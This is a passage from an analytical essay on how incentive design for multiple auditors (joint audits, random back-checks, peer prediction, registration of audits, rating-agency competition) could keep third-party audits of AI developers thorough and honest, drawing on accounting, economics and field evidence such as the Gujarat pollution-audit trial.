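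They applied this to Europe's largest non-financial companies from 2009 to 2016, comparing France with 15 other countries. Abnormal accruals averaged 2.0% of assets in France and 2.6% elsewhere. After adjustment for size, profitability and other differences, the gap was about 0.5 percentage points and not statistically significant. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 points lower in France to 0.1 points higher, so the result is compatible with either no benefit from joint audits or a large one.

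A study of this kind could easily miss a real improvement. As an illustration, suppose that 10% of companies inflate their accruals by 5% of assets, and that a second, independent auditor reduces the share of these cases that escape from 30% to 9%. Undetected manipulation would then fall from 3% of companies to 0.9%. But the average abnormal accruals across all companies would fall by only about 0.1% of assets, which is far inside the study's margin of error of 0.6 points. An audit that caught over two-thirds of the previously missed frauds would look like no improvement at all. (The effect would be larger if the second auditor also deterred companies from cheating.)

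France did worse on another measure that Garcia-Blandon and colleagues used. French companies were more likely to report profits that only just beat a benchmark, a pattern that researchers associate with massaged figures. But France also appoints its auditors for fixed six-year terms and restricts the other services they can sell to their clients, and the comparison between countries cannot separate the effects of these rules from the effect of having two auditors.

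Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026), in *Mandated joint audits*, reached a more positive conclusion with a different measure. They judged quality by how readily auditors issued going-concern opinions, in which auditors warn that a company may not survive. In their large European sample, French joint audits cost more but were associated with lower audit risk, and they concluded that the higher fees paid for additional effort. Going-concern opinions reflect the auditor's own decisions more directly than accruals do. But an auditor who issues more warnings may just be raising more false alarms, and the study again compares France with countries that have different laws.

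An experiment on the same kind of judgement suggests the opposite. In *Who's Watching?*, 47 senior auditors and partners from one Big Four firm assessed whether a company could stay in business, either in a joint audit setting, under internal review, or with no review. Those in the joint audit setting were the least sceptical. They approached the judgement in the same way as the others, so they seem to have been more lenient rather than lazier. Each group had only about 16 people, so the experiment needs repeating.

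Other small studies favour joint audits. Hegazy and Ebrahim (2022), in *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Quality?*, describe a 2012 study by Baldauf and Steckel in which joint auditors' reports were more cautious and more accurate. Hegazy and Ebrahim's own survey of auditors in Egypt also favoured joint audits, but it collected auditors' opinions and did not test their work.

Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues found limited evidence that joint audits improve quality and rather more that they raise costs. The newer studies don't overturn this, but they make it clearer that the accounting evidence isn't detailed enough to settle whether auditors free-ride. To measure that, researchers would need records of the hours each firm worked and the faults each found, which audit firms rarely release.

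### Paying auditors for the faults they find

A bounty is an obvious way to make auditors work harder. In the small model, if each auditor earns 10 for finding the fault, whether or not the other also finds it, each works as hard as it would alone, and both miss the fault only 3.0% of the time. If they must share the 10 when both find the fault, they work a little less and both miss it 5.5% of the time. Either scheme works better than making them split the loss.

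This assumes there is a fault to find. In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) show how bounties can fail when the examined company responds to the auditor. In their model of an AI auditing market, each company has one auditor, who decides whether to invest in good tools. The tools cost 1 and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time. An auditor without them catches nothing. Companies can see which kind of auditor they face before they decide whether to be careful, but the government that pays the auditors cannot.

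Suppose companies behave safely only under a good auditor, and the government pays 1.2 for each unsafe company caught. An auditor who buys the tools deters the company, so it finds nothing, earns no bounty and loses 1. An auditor who doesn't buy them faces an unsafe company, catches nothing and ends with 0. So auditors don't invest and companies stay unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help, because good auditors never collect it.

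Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor 1.2 and taking the money back from those who fail to catch an unsafe company. A good auditor deters the company and keeps 0.2 after paying 1 for the tools. A bad auditor ends with nothing, so any payment above 1 makes good auditing worthwhile. In their simulations, many auditors invested in the tools under this scheme, but some grew complacent once companies had become safe. Adding a bounty weakened the scheme.

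The scheme relies on the government later learning what auditors missed, which requires close monitoring of AI incidents. It may be hard to apply to faults that surface years later or never. It also seems odd that companies would know how good an auditor is while the government doesn't, though a company that works with an auditor every day might well find out first.

Bounties have another drawback that the model leaves out. They give auditors a reason to report doubtful faults, much as AuditBench's investigator could guess without penalty. Paying bounties for deliberately planted faults might solve both problems, because there would always be something to find and whoever planted the faults would know which reports were correct.

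### Separate reports on AI developers

In Deng and colleagues' model, auditors free-ride because they share responsibility. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues define a joint audit as one where the auditors plan together, divide the effort, review each other's work and are jointly liable for a single report. They distinguish it from a double audit, in which two auditors each do all the work, and from a dual audit, in which each examines different information and issues its own opinion.

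Outside auditors of AI, such as Transluce, mostly publish separately. Their work resembles a dual audit when they divide the claims between them, and a double audit when they check the same claims. The French and Danish evidence is about joint audits, which are a different arrangement, so Denmark's abolition of them does not prove that a second AI auditor is a waste of money.

Separate reports reduce free-riding only if readers can tell which auditor missed a problem. Suppose two organisations each publish a vague statement that they found no serious problems, and a serious problem then appears. If the press blames "the outside evaluators", the two share the damage to their reputations, much like auditors who split a loss. If each had stated which model version it tested, for what, and for how long, readers could blame the one that had examined the faulty part and passed it. This second case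 is closest to the last row of the table, where each auditor bears the loss from its own miss and neither gains from the other's work.

Most AI auditors also have almost nothing at stake except their reputation, because they have little money to pay damages and no settled body of law makes them liable. In finance, formal responsibility does seem to affect behaviour. A lead auditor in the United States can disclose that another firm audited part of the company and takes responsibility for that part. *For Divided Audit Disclosure, Benefits Can Outweigh Risks*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes Schmidt's finding that this disclosure appears to give lead auditors some protection from lawsuits and make them less accountable. Lead auditors made the disclosure in only 1.46% of the audits she studied, perhaps because clients dislike it. Clients dismissed 11% of these auditors within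 a year, compared with 7% of the others.

Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal for a lead auditor supported by specialists, the lead would have good reason to check the specialists' work. But a specialist named only in the acknowledgements would have much less to lose from a careless test, particularly if it is a small organisation working under a well-known one. If each specialist signed its own findings, the people who ran the tests would keep some of the responsibility, while the lead would still answer for the overall conclusion.

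The timing of the audits also affects how hard the auditors work. In the small model, suppose each auditor bears the full loss if both miss, but one finishes first and the other can see how thorough it was. The first auditor knows that if it does less, the second will do more. Its best effort falls from 1.10 to 0.58, the second auditor's rises to 1.39, and the fault escapes 13.9% of the time instead of 11.0%. Starting both audits together and hiding each auditor's progress from the other until both have recorded their findings would remove this opportunity to shift work.

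## Can one auditor's report keep another's honest?

An auditor who works hard and finds a fault may still report that there is none. The developer may have offered the auditor money, future contracts or just continued access to its models. Even occasional second audits can make lying too risky, as long as the first auditor can't predict when they will come.

Suppose a developer offers an auditor 100 to hide a fault. A second audit follows with probability p and exposes the lie half the time, and an exposed auditor pays a penalty of 1,000. On average the lie costs the auditor p × 0.5 × 1,000, so honesty pays at least as well as lying if

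500p ≥ 100

The auditor therefore stays honest if the second audit comes at least 20% of the time.

This assumes the reader can tell a lie from a mistake. In the running example, an honest auditor misses 30% of faults. Suppose 10% of auditors are corrupt and clear every faulty developer. When a second audit finds a fault in a developer that the first auditor cleared, the chance that the first auditor is corrupt is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27%. Nearly three-quarters of the penalties would fall on honest auditors. If the same auditor has cleared three faulty developers, and honest auditors' misses are independent, the chance rises to 80%. The reader therefore needs either several checks on each auditor or records that show what the auditor saw before it wrote its report.

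### When to send the second auditor

The best-known model of this problem is *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993). Shareholders employ a manager who knows more about the business than they do and use auditors' reports to decide how to reward or punish him. An internal auditor costs them nothing but may collude with the manager. An external auditor is expensive but, by assumption, never colludes. Kofman and Lawarree show that the best contract for the shareholders may be one in which they rely on the internal auditor and send in the external one at random.

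The alternative is to counter the manager's bribe by rewarding the internal auditor for each alarm. In the running example, honest auditors of 10,000 developers would raise 1,600 alarms, of which 900 are false. A reward of 100 per alarm would match the bribe, but it would cost 160,000 in total and tempt auditors to invent faults. Random checks are needed only among the 8,400 clean reports, because no developer would bribe an auditor to raise an alarm. Checking 20% of those reports means auditing 1,680 developers a second time, which is cheaper than the rewards if each audit costs less than about 95.

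Heavier fines for the examined party can increase the need for second audits because, as Kofman and Lawarree point out, a heavier punishment also raises the bribe that the manager is willing to pay. Suppose an honest report would bring the developer a fine of F. The developer would pay up to F for silence, minus the fine it can still expect from a second audit, or F(1 − 0.5p) in total. The auditor refuses if its expected penalty, 500p, is at least that much. With a fine of 100, the second audit has to take place 18% of the time, and with a fine of 300, 46%. With a fine of 1,000, it has to take place every time, and beyond that no amount of checking is enough unless the auditor's own penalty also rises. A regulator who increases fines for AI developers but keeps penalties for their auditors low could end up with less honest reports.

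Preventing every bribe may also cost more than it is worth. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996), some auditors would never take a bribe, but the principal can't tell which, so any reward for refusing bribes has to go to every auditor. If 5% of the auditors in the running example were dishonest, they would hide 35 of the 700 faults that auditors find. Rewards costing 160,000 would then come to about 4,600 for each additional fault reported. That could be worth paying to learn that a model helps people make weapons, but not to learn that a document is missing.

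### Monitors who can all be bribed

In their 1993 model, Kofman and Lawarree assume that the external auditor is honest. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) drops this assumption and considers several regulators who are all self-interested. It finds that dividing the tasks and information among them can still limit the damage they do, because each has less discretion to abuse.

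Suppose hiding a fault is worth 100 to half of developers and 60 to the rest, depending on their finances. A regulator who knows about both the fault and the finances can demand the full amount each time for staying quiet. A regulator who knows only about the fault will demand 60, which every developer will pay, because a demand for 100 would succeed only half the time and bring in 50 on average. The public can therefore keep this regulator honest with a reward of 60, while the better-informed regulator would sometimes need 100.

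Laffont and Martimort's result depends on regulators making only safe demands of this kind, which the examined firm accepts whatever its circumstances. In the example, it also depends on the two regulators not sharing their information, because together they could demand as much as a single regulator who knows everything.

A reader can also reward one corruptible auditor for exposing the other's silence. Suppose both find the same fault. If only one reports it, the other pays a penalty of 1,000, which goes to the one who reported. A bribe of 100 each won't keep them quiet, because either could earn 1,000 by reporting the fault alone. The developer would have to pay each of them at least 1,000.

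This stops working if the auditors collude. Reporting the fault gains them nothing as a pair, because one auditor's reward is the other's penalty, so they are better off sharing a bribe of any size. Auditors who check each other year after year can enforce such an agreement, since each can punish the other for breaking it. The agreement is harder to enforce if the reader picks the checker at random, or picks one whose work the first auditor will never check.

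### Paying an auditor according to another's report

So far, the second auditor has exposed lies by finding the truth. Economists have also asked whether a reader who never learns the truth could keep two auditors honest just by comparing their reports.

The idea comes from auction theory. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean considered bidders whose private valuations are correlated. A company that thinks an oil field is rich, for example, will expect rival bidders to think so too. The seller can therefore attach a side bet to each bid that pays out according to the other bids. The seller designs these bets so that an honest bidder breaks even on average and a bidder who understates its valuation loses money. With large enough bets, the seller can induce honest bids and keep all the gains from the sale. The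 bets have to be larger when the correlation is weaker. The scheme also assumes that bidders don't mind risk, can pay any loss and don't collude.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) applies similar reasoning to reviewers and raters. Its method, peer prediction, treats each rater's report as a forecast of what another rater will report and pays the rater for the forecast's accuracy.

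Simply paying auditors to agree would not work. Suppose an auditor in the running example has found signs of a fault. The alarm might be false, and the other auditor might miss a real fault, so there is only a 36% chance that the other auditor will also report one. An auditor who wanted to agree would therefore report "clean". Peer prediction avoids this by taking into account how rare alarms are. An auditor who found nothing expects the other to report a fault only 12% of the time. So the reader treats "fault" as a forecast of 36% and "clean" as a forecast of 12%, and pays

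100 × [1 − (outcome − forecast)²]

where the outcome is 1 if the other auditor reports a fault and 0 if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest forecast earns the most on average.

| This auditor's report | Other auditor reports a fault | Other auditor reports "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 59.4 | 86.9 |
| Clean | 22.8 | 98.5 |

*Illustration: what the auditor earns under peer prediction.*

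When one auditor is honest, the other earns 76.9 on average by reporting a fault it has found and 71.1 by hiding it. If it has found nothing, it earns 89.3 by saying so and 83.5 by inventing a fault. It earns 5.8 more by being honest in both cases, so honesty by both auditors is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither has a reason to change its behaviour while the other stays honest.

But honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If one auditor always says "clean", the other earns 98.5 by saying "clean" and 86.9 by reporting a fault, whatever it has found. Always saying "clean" is therefore an equilibrium too, and each auditor earns more from it than the average of 87.3 it would earn if both were honest. The auditors don't have to conspire to end up there, because it's enough for each to expect the other to always say "clean".

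Bribes make the problem worse. The honesty bonus of 5.8 can't offset a bribe of 100 unless the reader multiplies all the payments by about 17. Miller and colleagues suggest scaling up payments to induce more effort, but scaling also raises the gain from agreeing on "clean" from 11.7 to about 201. An auditor who expects the other to say "clean" would then gain 301 by hiding a fault, including the bribe. With a penalty of 1,000, keeping that auditor honest would take random second audits 60% of the time, compared with 20% without peer prediction.

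Auditors could also coordinate on something other than the truth. If each knows the other will probably base its report on a well-known public benchmark, each can predict the other's report better from the benchmark than from its own investigation. Peer prediction would then reward them for repeating the benchmark result and leaving out anything unusual they found.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method with less bias towards the consensus. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and an answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of auditors reported a fault when the group had predicted 15%, reporting a fault would score well even though most auditors disagreed. The method suits surveys with many respondents, but few AI developers will ever have more than a handful of auditors.

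### Auditors who lean the same way

An auditor can mislead readers without being bribed if it wants them to worry a little less than the evidence warrants, perhaps because it thinks the public overreacts to AI risks. Readers who know this will discount what it tells them, which limits how much it can communicate.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out this limit in 1982 for advice that nobody can verify. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the auditor wants the reader to believe it is 10 points lower than it is. The auditor can't credibly report an exact figure, because the reader would add 10 and the auditor would then understate the risk by more. It can credibly report only whether the risk is above or below 70. The reader then assumes a risk of 85 if the report says above and 35 if it says below. When the true risk is exactly 70, the auditor would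 like the reader to believe 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so it has no reason to prefer either report.

In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan asked whether consulting a second expert helps when both experts know the truth perfectly and the second speaks after hearing the first. They found that consulting both is always better if the experts are biased in opposite directions, but never better than consulting the less biased one alone if they are biased in the same direction. An auditor who wants readers to worry more has a reason to correct another who has understated a risk, while an auditor who wants them to worry less has little reason to do so. Even experts with opposing biases don't reveal everything in a single round, though they may if the first gets a chance to reply.

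The model assumes these experts never make mistakes, so it leaves out one of the main reasons for a second audit. Two auditors who both sympathise with developers can still correct each other's errors, but however skilled they are, they are less useful against deliberate understatement than one sympathetic auditor and one sceptic.

*Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, argues that opponents may also be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator. Suppose a regulator may tighten the limits on a model, relax them or leave them alone. It needs somebody to look for evidence for tightening and for relaxing them, but it can base rewards only on its decision. Each search costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out and the limits stay as they are.

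A neutral investigator who does one search has a 40% chance of causing a change in the limits. Doing both raises this only to 48%, because success in one direction can undo success in the other. To make the second search worthwhile, the regulator has to pay the investigator 12.5 whenever the limits change. That averages 6, for two searches that together cost 2. If the regulator instead hires two advocates, one for each direction, and pays each only when its side wins, each wins 24% of the time. A prize of 4.17 then covers each advocate's cost, and the regulator pays the two an average of 2 in total. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no reward for a change could persuade one investigator to do both.

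A developer that writes a safety case is already an advocate for releasing its model. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument suggests hiring an auditor to attack the safety case and having someone else weigh the two sides. An advocate may hide evidence that hurts its side, but its opponent has a good reason to look for that evidence.

### Why the second auditor may copy the first

An auditor that is neither biased nor bribed may still hide what it found because it is afraid to disagree with the other auditors. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained this behavior with a model of managers in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). Skilled managers tend to see the same things because they see something real, while unskilled managers see only noise. When two managers disagree, observers conclude that at least one of them is probably unskilled. The manager who decides second may therefore ignore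 their own information and copy the first.

Suppose half of all auditors are skilled, and that all skilled auditors reach the same finding, which is right 80% of the time. An unskilled auditor's finding is a coin toss. Half of all systems are faulty, and nobody, including the auditors, knows who is skilled. A reader who takes both reports as honest, and later learns whether the system was faulty, would judge the second auditor as follows.

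| The second auditor's report | Agreed with the first | Disagreed with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

*Illustration: the chance that the second auditor is skilled, once the truth is known.*

An auditor's reputation suffers much less when another auditor makes the same mistake than when it is wrong alone, because even skilled auditors are sometimes wrong together. Suppose the second auditor has found a fault and learns that the first reported none. It now thinks each of them is equally likely to be right. On average, readers will put its chance of being skilled at 33% if it reports the fault and at 56% if it copies the first auditor. It may well copy, which would leave readers with two clean reports that contain only one auditor's findings.

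If each auditor submits a sealed report before learning what the other found, the second can't copy the first. The developer also has to keep the first auditor's findings from the second, since it will usually have seen a draft of the first report and may be willing to mention a favourable conclusion.

Sealing the reports doesn't stop each auditor from guessing what the other will report. When faults are rare, an auditor who has found one should still expect the other to report "clean", as in the peer prediction example. An auditor who cares only about matching the other's report would then hide the fault. Readers can reduce this temptation by judging auditors on whether they find deliberately planted faults, which rewards accuracy rather than agreement.

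### Back-checks on pollution audits in Gujarat

The best field evidence on keeping auditors honest comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, calls it the first randomised trial of an environmental regulation.

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit yearly pollution audits to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. This suggests that auditors often didn't take all the measurements they reported.

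Working with the regulator, the researchers put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. They randomly assigned auditors to the 233 plants and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. From the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. For a team with 15 plants in the scheme, the difference would be 262,500 rupees, so a few back-checks could affect a large part of its income.

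Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also made back-checks at plants still under the old rules to measure how honest the auditors were. The table includes the results for suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
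| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

*"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.*

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Some of this gap may not be dishonesty, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the back-checks were a surprise. But cleaner audit days would not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, and plants under the new rules also knew the audit dates in advance.

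The new rules made individual firms report more honestly, rather than just attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules than at the others. These firms evidently knew how to do an honest audit and did one when it was in their interest.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator used its powers. It rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit but usually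 threatened to close or cut off the worst, so only the worst had much to fear from honest reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show how much of this the back-checks achieved, because every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. A plant that can choose its auditor will still prefer a lenient one, so back-checks alone would give an auditor only a weak reason to be honest. Without back-checks, better-paid auditors could keep the extra money, or hand some of it back to the plant, and report as they did before.

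Two comparisons hint at the separate effects. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when accuracy bonuses began, although actual pollution there seemed to be falling. After the researchers started surprise checks under the old rules, audit firms that had recently had a client checked also became more accurate under those rules. Neither comparison was randomised, and the researchers call the evidence on the surprise checks tentative.

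The back-checkers were also auditors, but of a different class of plant, so they and the auditors they checked would never compete for clients. This probably made collusion less likely, but Duflo and colleagues warn that the two groups might begin to collude if the system ran for more than two years.

The closest equivalent for AI comes from Brundage and colleagues, who suggest that an oversight body have a different auditor redo some finished audits. The Gujarat results suggest that these repeat audits should be unpredictable and should affect the first auditor's income. Comparing the two audits would be harder than in Gujarat, where the auditor and back-checker measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and procedures.

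### Two supervisors for one bank

American bank supervision tests what happens when two monitors examine the same firm without any such incentives. After a 1994 law, state and federal supervisors took turns examining many state-chartered banks, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ended in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), which affected the bank's deposit insurance premiums, among other things. The timetable was set in advance, so a bank in trouble couldn't arrange to get the more lenient examiner.

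*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that the two kinds of supervisor gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal supervisors were consistently tougher. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, but only 45% of upgrades. Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of its typical variation over time. The difference was largest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

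Federal examiners tended to lower a bank's rating, and state examiners then tended to raise it. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as state supervisors counteracting federal ones. Some of the upgrades could reflect real improvement, if banks fixed their problems after a federal examination. But the gap between federal and state ratings hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for profits, capital and size, so it seems to come mainly from the examiners.

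The gap between federal and state ratings might have meant only that federal examiners were too harsh, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. Banks whose federal ratings had been unusually severe compared with their state ratings were more likely to end up in serious trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap was associated with a 40% higher likelihood. States with wider gaps also had more bank failures. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that lenient ratings caused the failures, but the findings make it less likely that the federal examiners' concerns were unfounded.

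Bribery doesn't seem to explain the leniency, since the researchers found no sign that state supervisors went easy on banks in the hope of jobs there. State supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was high, which suggests that they worried about the local economy. They were also more lenient where they were short of money and trained staff. A penalty for lying would do little about either cause, and it couldn't make an auditor report a fault that the auditor didn't have the staff to find.

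Taking turns also seems to have weakened supervision. Many banks had both a federal and a state examination in every period before they switched to alternating examinations. After the switch, their ratings improved relative to those of similar national banks, and they reported fewer bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the rotation was more lenient, assuming that the tougher supervisor's view had prevailed when both examined a bank in the same period. Banks also adjusted some figures in the two quarters before a federal examination. An AI developer might similarly tidy up before the stricter of two auditors arrives.

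The second set of ratings was very informative about the first, but it didn't make the state supervisors any stricter. The gap persisted after years of rotation and seems to have had few consequences for them. According to Agarwal and colleagues, federal agencies decided whether to accept a state's examinations based on the type of report it produced, its budget and its accreditation by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which is the state supervisors' own professional association, as CSBS (2012) explained in a letter to the researchers. None of these criteria involved comparing a state's ratings with the federal ones. In Gujarat, by contrast, an auditor whose readings didn't match the back-checks earned up to a third less.

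## What if the developer picks its auditors and controls what they publish?

The banks that Agarwal and colleagues studied couldn't choose which supervisor would examine them next. AI developers choose their own auditors and often have some control over what those auditors publish. A developer could commission several audits and show readers only the favourable ones, a practice known as report shopping. Extra audits can then leave readers worse informed than a single audit would.

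Suppose a developer in the running example can commission several independent audits in private and publish one clean report. A faulty developer gets a clean report from a single auditor 30% of the time. With three auditors, the chance that at least one misses the fault is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and with five it is 83%. A sound developer almost always gets a clean report from at least one of three auditors.

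Of 10,000 developers, 657 faulty and 8,991 sound ones could show at least one clean report after three audits. A reader who sees one clean report out of a possible three should put the chance of a fault at 6.8%, not the 3.6% that would apply if there had been only one audit. The chance is the same if the developer commissions the audits one at a time and stops at the first clean report. A regulator who blocks releases when the chance of a fault is above 5% should block this one. This also hurts sound developers, because a single clean report can no longer satisfy that regulator.

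| Results of all three audits | Developers per 10,000 | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 6,588 | 0.4% |
| Two clean, one alarm | 2,376 | 8.0% |
| One clean, two alarms | 684 | 64.5% |

*Illustration: what one published clean report may conceal.*

Independent errors make a second report valuable when readers see both, but they also make it easier for a developer to shop for a clean report. With two independent auditors, a faulty developer gets at least one clean report 51% of the time. This falls to 40.5% if the auditors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 30%, the same as with one auditor, if the second copies the first.

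A developer may also have an honest reason to want another opinion. A single auditor would wrongly raise an alarm about 900 of the 9,000 sound developers, but with three auditors, only nine sound developers would get no clean report at all. However, the number of faulty developers without a clean report would also fall, from 700 to 343. A developer that disputes an alarm could publish both the first auditor's report and the second, so that readers can weigh them.

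### Registering every audit

If developers had to publish every audit they commissioned, readers would know which row of the table applied. A weaker rule would only require them to register each audit before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

Registration can be effective even if the developer is still allowed to withhold results. Suppose readers know that three audits took place but see only one report, which is clean. A developer with two clean reports would have published both, so readers should assume that the other two auditors raised alarms and put the chance of a fault at 64.5%. Developers with more clean reports therefore have a strong reason to publish them.

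This reasoning is less reliable if reports also go missing for innocent reasons. Suppose a developer registers two audits and publishes one clean report. The chance of a fault is 20.6% if only alarms go missing, but 9.1% if one in five clean reports also never appears, perhaps because of a dispute over confidential material. Readers therefore need to know why a report is missing.

An auditor can supply some of this information itself. Apollo Research keeps a public list of its work, *Scheming research*, where the entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reads, "We declined to provide any formal assessment". An auditor might decline because it had too little time or didn't trust its own tests, so the entry doesn't show that Apollo found a problem. But it does keep readers from assuming that Apollo assessed the model and found nothing wrong.

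Registration doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor. If an auditor detects only 40% of faults and raises false alarms as often as the others, there is still a 6.9% chance of a fault after it issues a clean report. That is about the same risk as when a developer shops among three better auditors, but here the developer has no unfavorable report to hide.

### Why more rating agencies can mean worse ratings

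Credit rating agencies have the same problem. They grade bonds by how likely the issuer is to default, and the issuer usually pays for the rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes a market where issuers typically paid only if the agency published its rating. An issuer who disliked a proposed rating could refuse it and try another agency. Brian Clarkson, then president of the agency Moody's, admitted that there was "a lot of rating shopping". He added that the market didn't know which agencies had looked at a deal but not been hired to rate it.

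Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp used a model in 2009 to argue that issuers can inflate their ratings by shopping among agencies, even if every agency truthfully reports what it finds. As Bolton and colleagues summarise the argument, noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to exploit naive investors.

Suppose three auditors estimate a risk, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the three will average 8.5 points too low. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the lowest will average 1.7 points too low. A developer therefore gains most from picking the lowest estimate when the science is least settled, as it is in much of AI safety testing.

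Bolton and colleagues' own model adds agencies that may lie. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agency gets an imperfect private signal of which it is. Each agency then offers the issuer a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand these incentives, while "trusting" investors take ratings at face value. An agency loses some of its reputation if it gives a good rating to an investment that later defaults.

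Two rating agencies could give investors more information than one, but they also give the issuer two chances of a good rating. The issuer can buy only the favourable rating and use it to sell to trusting investors. In a one-period model, Bolton and colleagues found that the market was less efficient with two agencies than with one under a broad range of conditions. When they added a second period, so that a good reputation brought future business, this held under all conditions.

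The model also predicts that agencies inflate ratings more in a boom, when more investors trust the ratings and defaults are less likely to expose a bad one. Agencies give more generous ratings to issuers who bring them a lot of business, which fits Apollo Research's warning about auditors who depend on a handful of large developers.

Bolton and colleagues considered a reform that New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main rating agencies, under which issuers pay upfront regardless of the rating. In their model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings but doesn't stop issuers from hiding bad ones. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require disclosure of every rating an issuer requests. They warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may invest less in getting the rating right, so somebody may need to oversee its methods. Even then, issuers could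 approach only the agencies they expect to be generous.

### What happened when another agency arrived

The evidence on real competition between rating agencies seems contradictory. In a 2011 article, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, which challenged the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). As competition from Fitch increased in the corporate bond market, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default.

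Dion Bongaerts, Martijn Cremers and William Goetzmann asked in 2012 why a company that already had ratings from Moody's and S&P would buy a third from Fitch. Many investors face rules that treat "investment grade" bonds more favourably than riskier ones. Under common versions of these rules, the lower of two ratings counts, or the middle of three. A third rating can therefore lift a bond into investment grade but can never push it out. Bongaerts and colleagues found that third ratings mattered mainly when Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, and added little information about the risk of default. Their evidence didn't support the explanation that companies were shopping for better ratings.

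The same rule would weaken AI audits. Suppose a developer needs clean reports from two auditors but can call in a third if the first two disagree.

| Rule | Faulty developers that pass | Sound developers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two auditors must give a clean report | 9% | 81% |
| A third auditor breaks ties | 22% | 97% |

*Illustration: independent auditors from the running example.*

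The third audit more than doubles the share of faulty developers that pass, even though readers can see every report. It also clears many sound developers that were wrongly flagged, so the rule could still make sense for minor faults. For severe faults, a regulator should investigate the alarm instead of letting a third audit override it.

Han Xia (2014) found the opposite of Becker and Milbourn when investors paid the new agency, Egan-Jones. After Egan-Jones began to cover a company, S&P's ratings of that company became more responsive to credit risk, and changes in those ratings gave investors more information. Xia attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation.

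These results are easier to reconcile when we consider who each new agency's customers were. Fitch competed for issuers' fees, so a strict agency risked losing clients to it. Egan-Jones couldn't take issuers' fees from S&P, but it could embarrass S&P by warning investors first. In Bongaerts and colleagues' study, the rules gave issuers a reason to buy a third rating whether or not it was informative.

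None of the studies assigned agencies to companies at random. Fitch may have grown fastest where companies were becoming harder to rate, and Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover. Still, the pattern suggests that a second auditor is more likely to improve the first one's work if the developer isn't its customer. An agency like Egan-Jones can work from public accounts without the company's permission, but an AI auditor that needs to see unreleased models or training data depends on the developer for access, whoever pays the auditor.

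### Who chooses and pays the auditors?

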